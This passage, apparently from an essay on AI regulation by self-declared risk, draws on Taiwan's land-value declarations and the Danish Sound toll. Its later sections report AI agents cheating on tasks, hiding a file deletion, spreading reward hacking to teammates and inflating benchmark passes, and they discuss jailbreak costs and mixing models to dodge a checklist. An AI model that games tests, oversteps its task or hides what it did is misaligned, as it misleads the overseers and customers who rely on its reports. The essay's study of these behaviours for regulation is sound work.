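| 1968, cities, almost all repeat declarations | 800,317 | 19.7% | 79.9% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 1970, areas new to the scheme | 314,705 | 31.4% | 68.1% | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| 1977, first declarations, mostly outside cities | 8,312,846 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1978, first declarations, remote townships | 1,318,899 | 87.1% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 0.07% |
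| 1978, repeat declarations, Taiwan province | 4,656,505 | 16.3% | 81.8% | 1.8% | 0.08% |

In the three rounds from 1964 to 1970, the owners in the fourth column all declared exactly 80 percent of the official figure, and almost everyone else repeated that figure. Two neighbours who valued their plots very differently would usually have chosen between these two options, so a reader of the register would have learned little beyond what the valuation committee already believed.

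In 1964, owners declared values for more than 98 percent of plots, and Taiwan Review called the early returns satisfactory. A regulator that judged the scheme by the number of completed declarations would have called it a success, but a high response rate is no evidence that the declared values were accurate.

Brown judged it a success, writing that the tax provisions did not work perfectly, "but they do work". He quotes land bureau figures showing that large landowners had sold 28 percent of their urban land and that the number of absentee owners had fallen by 59 percent. These figures measure changes in land ownership, so they don't show whether the declared values were accurate.

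### Why the threat was weak

In *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, Chang (2012) tested the accuracy of the declarations with data from 1954 to 1977. Most landowners declared less than market value, which Chang considers rational, mainly because the chance that the government would take their land was much lower than the tax rate. In a piece for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Chang describes the pattern in the Taiwan studies as systematic under-compensation of owners whose land the government took.

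This is the farmer's problem with the tax rate t far above L(v), the chance of a sale at the true value. Suppose that a plot is worth NT$100,000, the tax is 1.5 percent, and the government takes one plot in 1,000 each year (an invented rate). An owner who declares NT$80,000 saves NT$300 a year in tax. She also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing NT$20,000, but that is an average loss of only NT$20 a year, one-fifteenth of what she saves.

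To remove that profit at a tax rate of 1.5 percent, the government would have had to buy or take about one plot in 67 every year, or more than 11,000 of the 762,330 plots declared in 1964. It could have bought fewer by concentrating on the lowest declarations, but only if owners believed officials could identify them. A safety regulator that was the only body allowed to challenge developers would have the same problem, though with far fewer declarations to check.

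劉 observes that ordinary people under-declared the value of their land because they knew the government could not afford to buy it. The government could in principle recover its money by auctioning the land, but auctions do badly when prices fall, because buyers tend to disappear. The thesis cites Vancouver, where few people bid for land that the city auctioned for unpaid taxes in the years after the First World War, and Qingdao, which had similar trouble under German rule.

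Taiwan's legislature later tried to make the budget for buying land go further by paying partly in bonds. Under the Act as printed in the presidential gazette, 總統府公報's *實施都市平均地權條例* (1968), an owner received cash for the first NT$33,000 of the price, an increasing proportion of land bonds above that, and only bonds for any part above NT$200,000. For a plot bought at NT$300,000, the owner would have received NT$61,800 in cash and NT$238,200 in bonds. The Act also let the government resell the land at any time. Bonds made purchases easier for the government to afford, and they probably made owners more afraid of a purchase, because few would choose bonds over land.

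Some owners had the opposite incentive, to declare too high a value. Land reserved for streets and drains could be exempt from land tax, and its owner knew that the government would probably take it. If the land was exempt, a high declaration cost the owner nothing and could bring a large payment, the same problem that a predictable railway would cause. In 1958, Taiwan's legislature therefore banned declarations above the posted value for land set aside for public use. The ban remained in 總統府公報's *實施都市平均地權條例* (1964).

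Bell and Parchomovsky (2006), in *Taking Compensation Private*, propose to deal with the low chance of a taking by having the owner name a price only after the government announces that it wants the property. If the government declined to pay, the owner could not sell for less than that price during her lifetime without paying the shortfall, and the price would also become the benchmark for her property tax. In their example, a Chicago family's home is worth $400,000 to the family and $300,000 on the market, and the city taxes it as if it were worth $200,000. If the family asks for $400,000 and the city declines to buy, the resale restriction and the tax benchmark are both set at $400,000.

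The proposal needs no estimate of how often the government buys, because the government is already considering a purchase when the owner declares a value. Bell and Parchomovsky acknowledge that a city could abuse the system by announcing takings it did not intend to carry out, just to raise tax bills. To address this, they propose separating what the owner pays from what the government collects. The proposal produces values only for properties the government has singled out, so it would not give a regulator a register covering everyone.

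### A later tax that rewarded higher figures

Taiwanese owners sometimes declared more than the lower limit. In the remote townships that declared for the first time in 1978, owners declared the full posted value for 87 percent of plots, while 82 percent of repeat declarations that year were below the posted value. This was probably partly because the government taxed the rise in a plot's value between its first declaration and its sale, so a low first declaration increased the taxable gain. Repeat declarations affected only the yearly tax.

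At the rates Brown gives, an owner who declared a plot at its full posted value of NT$100,000 and later sold it for NT$150,000 would pay 20 percent of her NT$50,000 gain, or NT$10,000. If she had declared NT$80,000, her gain would be NT$70,000 and the tax NT$14,000. The lower declaration saves her NT$300 a year at the basic rate but costs her NT$4,000 when she sells, so she comes out ahead only if she keeps the land for more than 13 years.

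The counts fit this explanation. In both large rounds of repeat declarations, about four-fifths of plots were declared below the posted value, and the share was lower in every round of first declarations. But the comparison is only suggestive, because much of the land in the first-time rounds of 1977 and 1978 was rural, and its owners may have differed from city owners in other ways. In 1970, owners in areas new to the scheme still chose the lower limit for 68 percent of their plots.

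Still, the second tax made low figures costly without needing anyone to buy or challenge anything. It applied automatically at sale, when the owner had cash to pay it. But it only encouraged owners to declare the figure that suited their own plans, so someone who never meant to sell could ignore it.

### How declaring became a formality

In 1977, the legislature extended the scheme to the whole island and wrote both limits into the Act. Declarations above 120 percent of the posted value counted as 120 percent, and those below 80 percent counted as 80 percent unless the government bought the land. The Act also based compensation for takings on a separate official valuation. This ended the link between declared value and compensation that Chang studied, so owners who declared too little no longer risked being underpaid when the state took their land.

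By 1978, some 97 percent of landowners in Taipei were declaring exactly 80 percent, so in 1986 the legislature made 80 percent the default for everyone who did not declare. This saved both owners and officials paperwork. In the committee debate, a legislator and the finance minister discussed the default as a tax discount. The legislator asked whether it could be 70 percent instead, and the minister refused because the accompanying cuts in tax rates would already cost more than NT$3 billion.

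Participation collapsed at once. In 1978, owners filed figures for 99.96 percent of the plots due for repeat declaration in Taiwan province. In 1987, they filed for 1.24 percent of the island's 21.3 million plots, and in 2010 for 2,747 of 19.5 million. The rule remains, though it no longer serves its purpose. Kaohsiung City Government still tells landowners in a tax leaflet that they must declare a value between 80 and 120 percent of the posted value, and that the figure will be 80 percent if they do not.

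Because owners' figures were tied to the posted value, disputes over taxes became disputes over the posted value. In 1987, local governments in Taiwan province more than tripled posted values on average. Tax bills jumped, some local councils rebelled, and officials had to grant discounts and reissue bills. Posted values averaged about 14 percent of normal market prices by 2000 and about 22 percent by 2010. An owner who accepted the default in 2010 therefore paid tax on roughly 18 percent of the land's market price.

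Taiwan's experience suggests that if an AI regulator adopted the same compromise, a published benchmark with a permitted range, most companies would choose the favourable edge of the range and spend their effort on lobbying over the benchmark. A regulator might be tempted by this compromise because it looks safer than letting companies declare any number.

### When buyer and seller agree on a false price

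Taiwan also used self-reporting for sale prices, because the tax on gains depended on them. If officials thought a reported price was too low, they returned it and gave the parties 20 days to correct it. If the parties did not, or the new figure was still too low, the valuation committee set a price. An owner who rejected the committee's price had 30 days to object, and the government could then buy the land at the price originally reported.

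劉 reports that buyers and sellers commonly conspired to under-report prices under this version, although it looks easier to police. There had been a real sale at a real price, and the two sides had partly opposed interests. A low reported price cut the seller's tax now but raised the buyer's tax on a later sale, because the government measured the buyer's gain from that price. But the seller could share the tax saving with the buyer, and a buyer who also expected to under-report had little reason to worry about the future bill.

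Officials were in a poor position to stop them. At first, officials had no published standard for deciding which prices were too low, and owners suspected them of making trouble on purpose. The valuation committees then drew up a secret standard. The land agents who handled owners' paperwork knew it well, and the secrecy gave officials an opportunity to demand bribes. In 1964, the legislature required the committees to publish a table of land values every six months as a reference for people reporting sales. From 1968, the committees published it once a year.

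After the table was published, nobody had to guess what officials would accept, but a seller who had received more than the value in the table could now safely report the table's value. Under the Act, anyone who falsified a price still faced detention or a fine of up to NT$1,000. In 1972, the government gave up checking prices and told tax offices to use the published values. The next year, it confirmed that it would not punish people who had sold for more. Government agencies and public companies had been reporting their true prices, which made it harder for them to acquire land because a seller could owe less tax by selling to a private buyer.

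An AI developer and a challenger could also both gain from keeping a failure out of the record. Taiwan's parties colluded without a formal cartel because they had a tax saving to divide and the official could not see the price.

### The purchases Taipei did make

Taipei did force sales in the early 1980s, but for a different offence, leaving building plots idle. Taiwan's Control Yuan, which investigates misconduct by government bodies, examined the episode after a former owner complained (監察院, 2026). A 1979 survey had found 8,142 idle plots in parts of the city that already had roads, drains and power, at a time when land prices were rising fast. In the first phase of a programme to develop them, the city gave the owners of 4,214 plots one year from July 1, 1980 to build on them.

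As the deadline approached, 81 percent of the land was still unbuilt. The law let the city either charge an extra tax on idle land or buy it, and many owners were waiting to see which it would choose. The city calculated that even the highest extra tax would be only 7.5 percent of declared value, too little to deter speculators when prices were rising so fast. In July 1981, the cabinet ruled out the tax and ordered the city to buy every plot that missed the deadline.

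By the end of June 1983, the unbuilt share had fallen from 81 to 19 percent. The city had bought only 117 plots, covering about 1.9 hectares, or 6.8 percent of the land that was still unbuilt. Cabinet officials attribute the fall to the threat of purchase. The threat cannot explain the whole drop, since some of the building would surely have happened anyway in a booming market, but this is the best evidence from Taiwan that a few purchases can change what many owners do. Leaving a plot empty was also much easier to prove than under-declaration, because officials could see an empty plot without knowing what it was worth to anyone.

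The choice of whom to buy from caused lasting trouble. One plot was in the name of the daughter of Fu Chaoshu, a newspaper publisher whom the authorities had pushed into leaving Taiwan after a political clash. She could not borrow to build because of a lawsuit over a mortgage on the plot. The city extended her deadline but bought the plot in 1983 for NT$14.6 million. She was left with NT$6.5 million after tax on the gain and unpaid land tax. After two failed auctions, the city sold the plot in 1987 for NT$27.7 million, nearly twice what it had paid.

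The investigators found strong grounds to suspect political persecution and asked the cabinet to review the case. They also criticised the city for failing to distinguish owners who were unable to build from those who chose not to. Surviving records cover 92 of the purchased plots, and more than half of those had several owners, who would have had to agree before building. Plots with lawsuits and divided ownership were likely to be among the last left empty, so a policy aimed at speculators could easily affect owners in legal difficulties.

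Officials had bought from only a few owners and could not easily show why they chose them. The Danish king's strategy of buying at random, whatever its drawbacks, would have left less room for suspicion of unfair treatment. Letting any outsider buy would also have helped, although outsiders might have used that right against their enemies. The city followed the central government's instructions and never carried out the later phases.

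### The Danish toll in practice

The Danish crown charged ships a toll at Elsinore for more than 400 years, but only part of it depended on the cargo's declared value. Gøbel's history of the toll and its account books, *Øresundstolden og dens regnskaber 1497-1857* (2010), dates the charge on cargo value to 1548. Ships from nations without special privileges paid 1 percent of the cargo's value on top of a fixed fee for the vessel. In 1567 the crown added a toll on particular goods, and clerks had to list each cargo item by item.

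Much of that later toll depended on quantity. On October 9, 1689, a Dutch skipper named Jacob Clasen Brandaris passed through with grain, buckwheat and potash from Danzig, bound for Amsterdam. He paid one daler for each of his 82 lasts of wheat (a last was a bulk measure for cargo), half a daler for each last of barley, and less for the rest. To work out the toll, the clerk needed to know how many lasts of each cargo were aboard, but not the price of wheat in Amsterdam. The tariffs that Denmark published for English and Dutch cargoes in the 1640s applied the 1 percent charge only to goods not on the list. The same principle gradually came to cover other nations and lasted until 1842.

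The king's right to buy cargoes, which economists have studied as a game, had a narrower use than the game suggests, because officials didn't need the owner's valuation where they could count barrels and look up a rate. It is unclear how often the king bought a cargo or what he did with it afterwards. In 1638, Christian IV quadrupled the toll on many goods and charged 80 percent on saltpetre. At that rate, the king's strategy in the game would have required him to buy 44 percent of the saltpetre cargoes.

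Foreign powers limited what the king could do. The Dutch, who dominated the trade, protested against the higher tolls, and after Denmark lost a war with Sweden in 1645, Christian had to accept that Dutch skippers need only show their papers and that customs officers could no longer search their ships. Toll income fell from 499,000 rigsdaler in 1641 to an average of 125,000 a year from 1645 to 1649. Most of that fall could have come from the drastic rate cuts the king conceded at the same time, so it does not measure dishonesty. But the Dutch, whose declarations mattered most, had negotiated their way out of inspection, and a large AI company with a powerful government behind it might try to do the same.

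The toll ended for reasons unrelated to honest valuation. The United States began to complain seriously in the 1830s, and Prussia and Britain supported its complaints. Shipowners resented both the payment and the stop at Elsinore, which often took a day or two. Denmark abolished the toll on April 1, 1857, in return for a single payment of 33.5 million rigsdaler from the seafaring nations.

### Many buyers, or none

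In Taiwan and at Elsinore, only the authorities could buy. Posner and Weyl mention that people have used related mechanisms extensively in horse racing and mutual insurance. Neither field relies on the state as buyer.

In a claiming race, each owner enters a horse at a stated price, and other owners may buy it at that price. A low price puts the horse against weaker rivals but makes another owner more likely to buy it. Buyers know horses, and several may want the same one, so L(p) can be much higher than for a plot of land in Taipei. However, a cheap horse may have an injury that only its stable knows about.

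Mutual insurance can work without a buyer. Suppose 100 villagers each declare the value of their house and agree that if one burns down, the others will pay its owner the declared sum, sharing the cost in proportion to their own declarations. A villager who declares too little saves on contributions but receives too little after a fire. If one house in 200 burns each year, contributions average about half a percent of declared value. This rate matches the chance of a fire without anyone having to set it, a match that Taiwan's government never achieved. A villager who has an average risk of fire and dislikes uncertainty does best to declare the true value.

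The villagers' scheme works because a villager who under-declares bears the loss if the house burns. The same scheme would not make an AI developer honest, because the loss from a model whose risk it understated may fall on strangers. Over-declaring is also risky, since a villager whose house is insured for twice its value might welcome a fire.

The table compares the government schemes.

| Case | How often the authorities bought | Buyer's funds | Hidden defects | Agreements and rules that prevented buying |
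|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, declared land values, 1954–77 | Never up to 1964; unclear afterwards | Owners knew the treasury was short of cash; from 1968 it could pay largely in bonds | None reported | From 1964, officials could tax at the posted value instead |
| Taiwan, reported sale prices, until 1972 | Unclear | The same treasury | Only buyer and seller knew the true price | Buyers and sellers commonly agreed on a false price; the government stopped checking |
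| Taipei, idle building land, 1981–83 | 117 plots, or 6.8% of the land still unbuilt | The city resold one plot for nearly twice its cost, after two failed auctions | Lawsuits, mortgages and divided ownership | The central government halted later phases |
| Danish Sound, declared cargo values, from 1548 | Unclear | The crown's own money | From 1645, officers could not search Dutch ships | Treaties gave favoured nations exemptions |

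## Choosing what the developer declares

In Harberger's scheme, a bidder enforces the owner's declared price by paying it and taking the farm. Nobody can take over a developer's risk at the declared level, so the designer of an AI scheme has to choose a quantity for developers to declare that outsiders can bet on or test.

A bet comes closest to Harberger's rule. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event using a ticket that pays a fixed sum if the event occurs. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the probability as the fair price at which the person would either buy or sell the ticket.

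Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a company's model leaks customer data this year. The company names a price, and an opponent decides whether to buy a ticket from the company or sell it one at that price, as in the shotgun clause between business partners. If the company thinks the chance of a leak is 10 percent, the ticket is worth $10 to it. If it names $6, the opponent can buy, and the company expects to lose $4. If it names $15, the opponent can sell, and the company expects to lose $5. At $10, it expects to break even whether the opponent buys or sells.

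That reasoning fails if the opponent knows more than the company. Suppose the opponent has found out whether the leak will happen. If the price is $10, the opponent buys when a leak is coming, which happens one time in ten and costs the company $90. The other nine times, the opponent sells, which costs the company $10 each time. The average loss is $18. If the company names a price of zero, it loses $100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. So the company does best to declare that there is no risk, even though it believes the risk is 10 percent. Developers usually know more than outsiders, but a laboratory that has spent a month attacking a model may know of a failure that the developer has never seen.

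A second objection is that the company may care about the declared price for reasons outside the bet. Say the ticket pays $1 million and the company believes the risk is 2 percent. Declaring 1 percent costs it $10,000 on average if the opponent buys, but if the lower figure brings in $50,000 of extra business, the company will under-declare. With a $10 million ticket, the same lie would cost $100,000. However, de Finetti's definition works best for small stakes, where losing a dollar hurts about as much as winning one helps. A cautious company facing a large bet may declare a price that differs from its real estimate just to limit its exposure. And if a disaster bankrupted the company, it would never have to pay in full on the tickets it had sold.

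A company that is unsure of the risk could name two prices, the most it would pay for a ticket and the least it would accept for one. Singh and colleagues draw on imprecise probability, a branch of mathematics that works with such ranges. A company that would buy the $100 ticket at $2 and sell it at $15 has declared a risk of between 2 and 15 percent. This partly answers the worry that giving a single figure for the risk of a catastrophe implies knowledge nobody has. If the fee depended on the upper figure, a company that raised that figure to allow for its uncertainty would also pay a higher fee.

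De Finetti's ticket settles only when the event happens or the year ends, but a regulator would like to find out sooner whether a declaration is wrong. The table lists four quantities a developer could declare, with invented examples.

| What the developer declares | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on defined tasks | The agent deletes files outside its folder at most once in 10,000 uses | Clearly more deletions than that on the same kind of task |
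| Cost of making the model fail | Getting the model to explain how to make a nerve agent costs at least $50,000 | A working attack that somebody will sell for less |
| Probability of an incident within a year | There is a 1 percent chance that the model leaks the records of 1,000 customers | No single outcome, only a pattern across many declarations |
| Expected loss in money | The model will do $1 million of damage a year to outsiders, on average | Records of losses, or proof that a figure behind the estimate is wrong |

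### A failure rate on defined tasks

Failure rates are the easiest of these to check, and some are already public. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

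Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. A scale of words such as "low" and "very low" could hardly express this nearly eightyfold difference.

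The averages need careful reading. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would an agent that cheated once in every 25 runs of every scenario. A customer who needs the one bad scenario would want to know which agent it was buying. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so this test alone would not refute a declaration of 2 percent. (How many runs a challenger needs is a question for the rules of a challenge.)

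Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the method used. An audit by the US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, later tested 22 models on Cybench tasks and found that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. Part of the gap arises because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while Kouremetis's is a share of passes only. The models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so passes obtained by cheating made up about 15 percent of all attempts. NIST warns that its counts show what its current tool detected in old transcripts and are not absolute claims about any model.

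Instructions also change how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models that cheating meant automatic failure and listed the forbidden behaviours, their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A developer could therefore truthfully declare the lower figure if the declaration assumed such a warning, even though few customers would write one.

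Agents also cheat more when they have seen teammates cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When those agents were given a new problem with a fresh record, 70 percent cheated again. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a customer who runs them in teams.

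A usable declaration therefore has to state the tasks, the instructions, whether the agent works alone, what counts as a failure, and how to detect one. The British government's AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses another AI model to read the transcripts and treats the results as lower bounds, because that model may miss some cases. If a developer's detector misses half of all failures and a challenger's misses none, the challenger will find twice the declared rate even if the model behaves the same in both tests.

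If the declaration lists the tasks it covers one by one, a challenger knows exactly what to run, but the developer can train the model to behave well on that list. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a developer can't sensibly make a binding promise about items it has never seen. One compromise would be to describe a class of tasks in public, publish some samples, and let the adjudicator draw new ones from the same class when a challenge arrives.

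Even an accurate cheating rate doesn't measure risk by itself. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to notice and more harmful.

### The cost of making the model fail

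Some failures happen only when somebody works to produce them. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) argued for measuring software security by the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break into is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money and can't reuse the attack on many victims.

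Schechter used a market to measure this cost. If a software company offers a reward for every new flaw, fixes each one, and eventually receives no more reports, it can claim that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward. An outsider can also buy a working attack on a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. If the attack sells for $100, breaking that product costs at most $100, because a criminal could have bought the same attack.

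This method is also probably the closest an AI scheme can come to a forced sale. If a developer declares that finding a working attack costs $50,000, it must pay that sum to anyone who brings a new one. A tester who finds one for $20,000 makes a $30,000 profit. The adjudicator has to check that the attack works, but doesn't need to audit what the tester spent. A developer that exaggerates the cost to look safer pays more for each attack, and one that declares a low cost pays a higher fee because a system that costs less to attack is riskier.

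*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes a version in which the reward rises until someone claims it. A reward that starts at $250 and grows by a dollar an hour reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report, and the company can advertise that figure. Ozment notes that the sum only approximates the cost to break, since testers also factor in their effort and risk. An unclaimed reward may also mean only that few people looked.

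The argument assumes that attackers want money. A thief who could steal $500 with a flaw would rather report it for $1,018. Someone who wants a nerve agent is not comparing the attack with a cash reward, and may have a budget far above any reward a developer would offer. A declared cost is still useful for showing how much such people would have to spend on an attack, but it doesn't show that they would rather sell the flaw.

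AI researchers have begun to measure models in this way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using the group's toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and the group counts one as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. In Schechter's terms, these estimates are upper bounds, because an attacker with better tools might spend less.

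The effort needed to break a model's safeguards depends on the type of misuse as well as the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A speaker in FAR.AI's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A declaration of the effort needed to "break the model" would therefore mean little unless it named the failure.

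A declared cost can become false even if the model doesn't change, because somebody may publish a new technique or cheaper AI agents may take over the search for attacks. The developer would have to renew the figure regularly, and the rules would have to say whether an attack invented after the declaration counts against it. Such an attack would count under a standing offer to buy attacks. The measure also doesn't cover cases where an agent deletes a customer's files without anyone attacking it.

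### A yearly probability, or a sum of money

The probability of an incident seems closer to what the public wants to know. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) gives the example of asking how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given time.

Hardly any evidence can refute a single company's declared probability of disaster. If a company declares an annual risk of 1 percent and the disaster happens, it can say it was unlucky. If nothing happens, the true risk could still be 10 percent, since nine out of ten years would be uneventful at that level. A regulator could learn more by pooling declarations. If 100 companies each declare 1 percent, it should expect about one incident a year. Five or more in a year would happen only about once in 300 years if the declarations were accurate and the incidents independent.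 But such a year would cast doubt on the declarations as a group without identifying which companies had under-declared, and the incidents may not be independent, because models that share a flaw may fail together.

Defining the incident matters as much as estimating its probability. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and used some deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. A company's declared yearly number of "incidents" could be off by a factor of about 30, depending on whether the rule counts all misbehaviour or only severe cases. Nobody has verified the reports,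 and they leave out failures that users never posted about.

Trout proposes that the government survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 10 percent of the group will put the risk above 1 percent, and 20 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. The method doesn't rely on refutation, so the government can pay the experts without waiting for a disaster.

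The developers would still gain by understating the risk, because their fees are based on the survey. Trout suggests paying much more for good answers, or leaving a developer's own answer out when calculating its fee. Collusion could defeat the method, and if the experts share a mistaken belief, the survey result will reflect it. The survey could supply a figure that no challenger can test, but it would be a substitute for a challenge right.

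An expected loss combines probability and damage into one amount, which would let a regulator set fees in proportion to harm. If customers use the file-editing agent 50 million times a year, it deletes files once in 10,000 uses, and each deletion costs $200 to repair, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A laboratory can check the deletion rate, and customers' records can show the repair cost.

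A disaster that would do $10 billion of damage adds $100,000 to the total if its yearly probability is one in 100,000, and $10 million if it is one in 1,000. The untestable part of the total could therefore be a tenth of the testable part or ten times as large. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) describe risk as the expected value of possible bad outcomes, but they warn that without data on actual harm, a risk score depends on how the scorer weighs competing risks. Under Trout's scheme, a government agency puts a value on each disaster and the survey supplies its likelihood, which at least stops developers from choosing the value of other people's lives.

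### From a failure to a catastrophe

A challenger can show that a model fails, but to show how likely a catastrophe is, they would need to know who will try to misuse the model, how much its help matters, and whether anyone will stop those people.

Even a large error in a declared rate may make little difference to the estimated risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer declares that its model gives dangerous help in 1 percent of attempts, and a laboratory demonstrates that the true rate is 20 percent. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 300 times would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once at the declared rate, and would almost certainly succeed at the true rate. If most attackers were that persistent, the probability of a catastrophe would rise by only about a twentieth. If the developer blocked accounts after three suspicious requests, the error would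 matter much more, because the chance of success within three tries would rise from 3 percent to 49 percent.

Very rare failures are a separate difficulty. A model that handles a billion requests will produce a one-in-ten-million failure about 100 times, yet a laboratory running 100,000 tests will probably never see it. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimated such failures from near misses. For each request, they measured the probability, however small, that the model would produce the harmful behaviour. They then tracked how the highest probability rose as they tried more requests.

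Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of a million requests will have a one-in-100 chance, and the tester can forecast this after trying only 10,000. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

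This could let a developer declare a rate for its whole customer base. It works only if later requests resemble the tested ones, and attackers search for requests that don't. Outsiders would also find it hard to replicate, because measuring a one-in-a-million chance without a million runs generally requires the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, which developers often don't reveal. A forecast is a weaker demonstration than a count, because the developer can dispute whether the pattern continues.

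In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates* (2025), Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate probabilities of harm using results from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. This makes the reasoning from test to risk easier to inspect, but the estimates depend on the scores. Kouremetis later found that cheating had inflated some models' pass rates on Cybench tasks as much as fivefold. An expert who took such a score at face value would overrate the model's hacking skill and miss its readiness to break rules. A challenger could correct the score, but the experts would then have to decide how much to change their estimates.

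A designer can choose between declarations that challengers can test and declarations about what people fear most. It seems better to attach penalties to the testable ones, such as failure rates and costs of attack, and to have developers publish their catastrophe estimates alongside them, without claiming that a challenge right keeps developers honest about those estimates.

### Why a checklist can fail

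A designer can still combine testable quantities into a bad rule. Singh and colleagues prove a theorem about when payments based on test results can separate companies that comply with a rule from those that don't.

In Singh and colleagues' model, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its service performs in tests. Each service has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each possible test result. The company knows this distribution, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants every compliant company to find some licence worth more than the fee on average, and every non-compliant company to find none. Singh and colleagues show that this is possible if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set.

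Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant. A limit on a single failure rate passes this test. If one model deletes files 12 times in 10,000 uses and another 20 times, a service that picks between them by coin toss deletes files 16 times in 10,000, so two models above a limit of 10 can't get below it by joining forces. Limits on an average loss work for the same reason. (Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so a service exactly at the limit must count as non-compliant. In practice this hardly matters.)

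Now suppose the regulator's checklist requires an agent to fail in fewer than 10 percent of coding tasks and fewer than 10 percent of email tasks.

| Service | Coding failures | Email failures | Meets the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14% | 2% | No |
| Model B | 2% | 14% | No |
| Coin toss between A and B for each task | 8% | 8% | Yes |

The company has improved neither model, but the combined service meets the checklist. The regulator can't solve this through its choice of payments. Suppose the entry fee is $1 million and the regulator offers a licence worth $1.1 million on average for the combined service. Half of that service's test results come from model A and half from model B, so the licence's average value for the service is halfway between its average values for A and B. The licence is therefore worth at least $1.1 million on average for at least one of the two models,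 and that model's owner will enter the market.

A rule avoids the problem if its non-compliant set is convex, because a straight line can always separate a closed convex region from a point outside it, and an average payment acts as such a line. A checklist's non-compliant set is usually not convex. A service breaks the checklist if it breaks any one item, so the non-compliant region is made of several overlapping pieces, and a mixture of services from two pieces can fall outside all of them, in the compliant region.

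Singh and colleagues demonstrate the weakness with three forbidden patterns of results. In each pattern, a different one of three outcomes occurs 30 percent of the time, and the other two occur 35 percent of the time each. A provider that picks among the three patterns at random produces each outcome a third of the time. A regulator that compares this evidence with each forbidden pattern separately grants a licence, because the evidence matches none of them. It would refuse the licence if it also forbade all mixtures of the three patterns.

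The same trick could make a declared cost of attack misleading. Suppose each of two models has a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of harmful requests to that model and 10 percent of requests to the other. If a company switches between the models at random, each jailbreak works half the time, so neither meets FAR.AI's three-quarters standard for a universal jailbreak when testers send each request once. The measured cost of finding a universal jailbreak may go up, even though an attacker who sends the same request three times will usually get an answer.

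One remedy is to forbid every mixture of forbidden services, as the stricter regulator did. For the coding and email checklist, this means requiring the two failure rates to total less than 10 percent. This rule excludes the combined service, but it also excludes an honest company whose single model fails in 6 percent of each kind of task. Another remedy is to replace the checklist with an average, for example by requiring the mean of the two rates to stay below 10 percent. This admits Model A, despite its 14 percent failure rate on coding. Singh and colleagues suggest substitutes of this kind for rules about the worst-served group of users. The choice between excluding good services and admitting uneven ones is a matter of policy.

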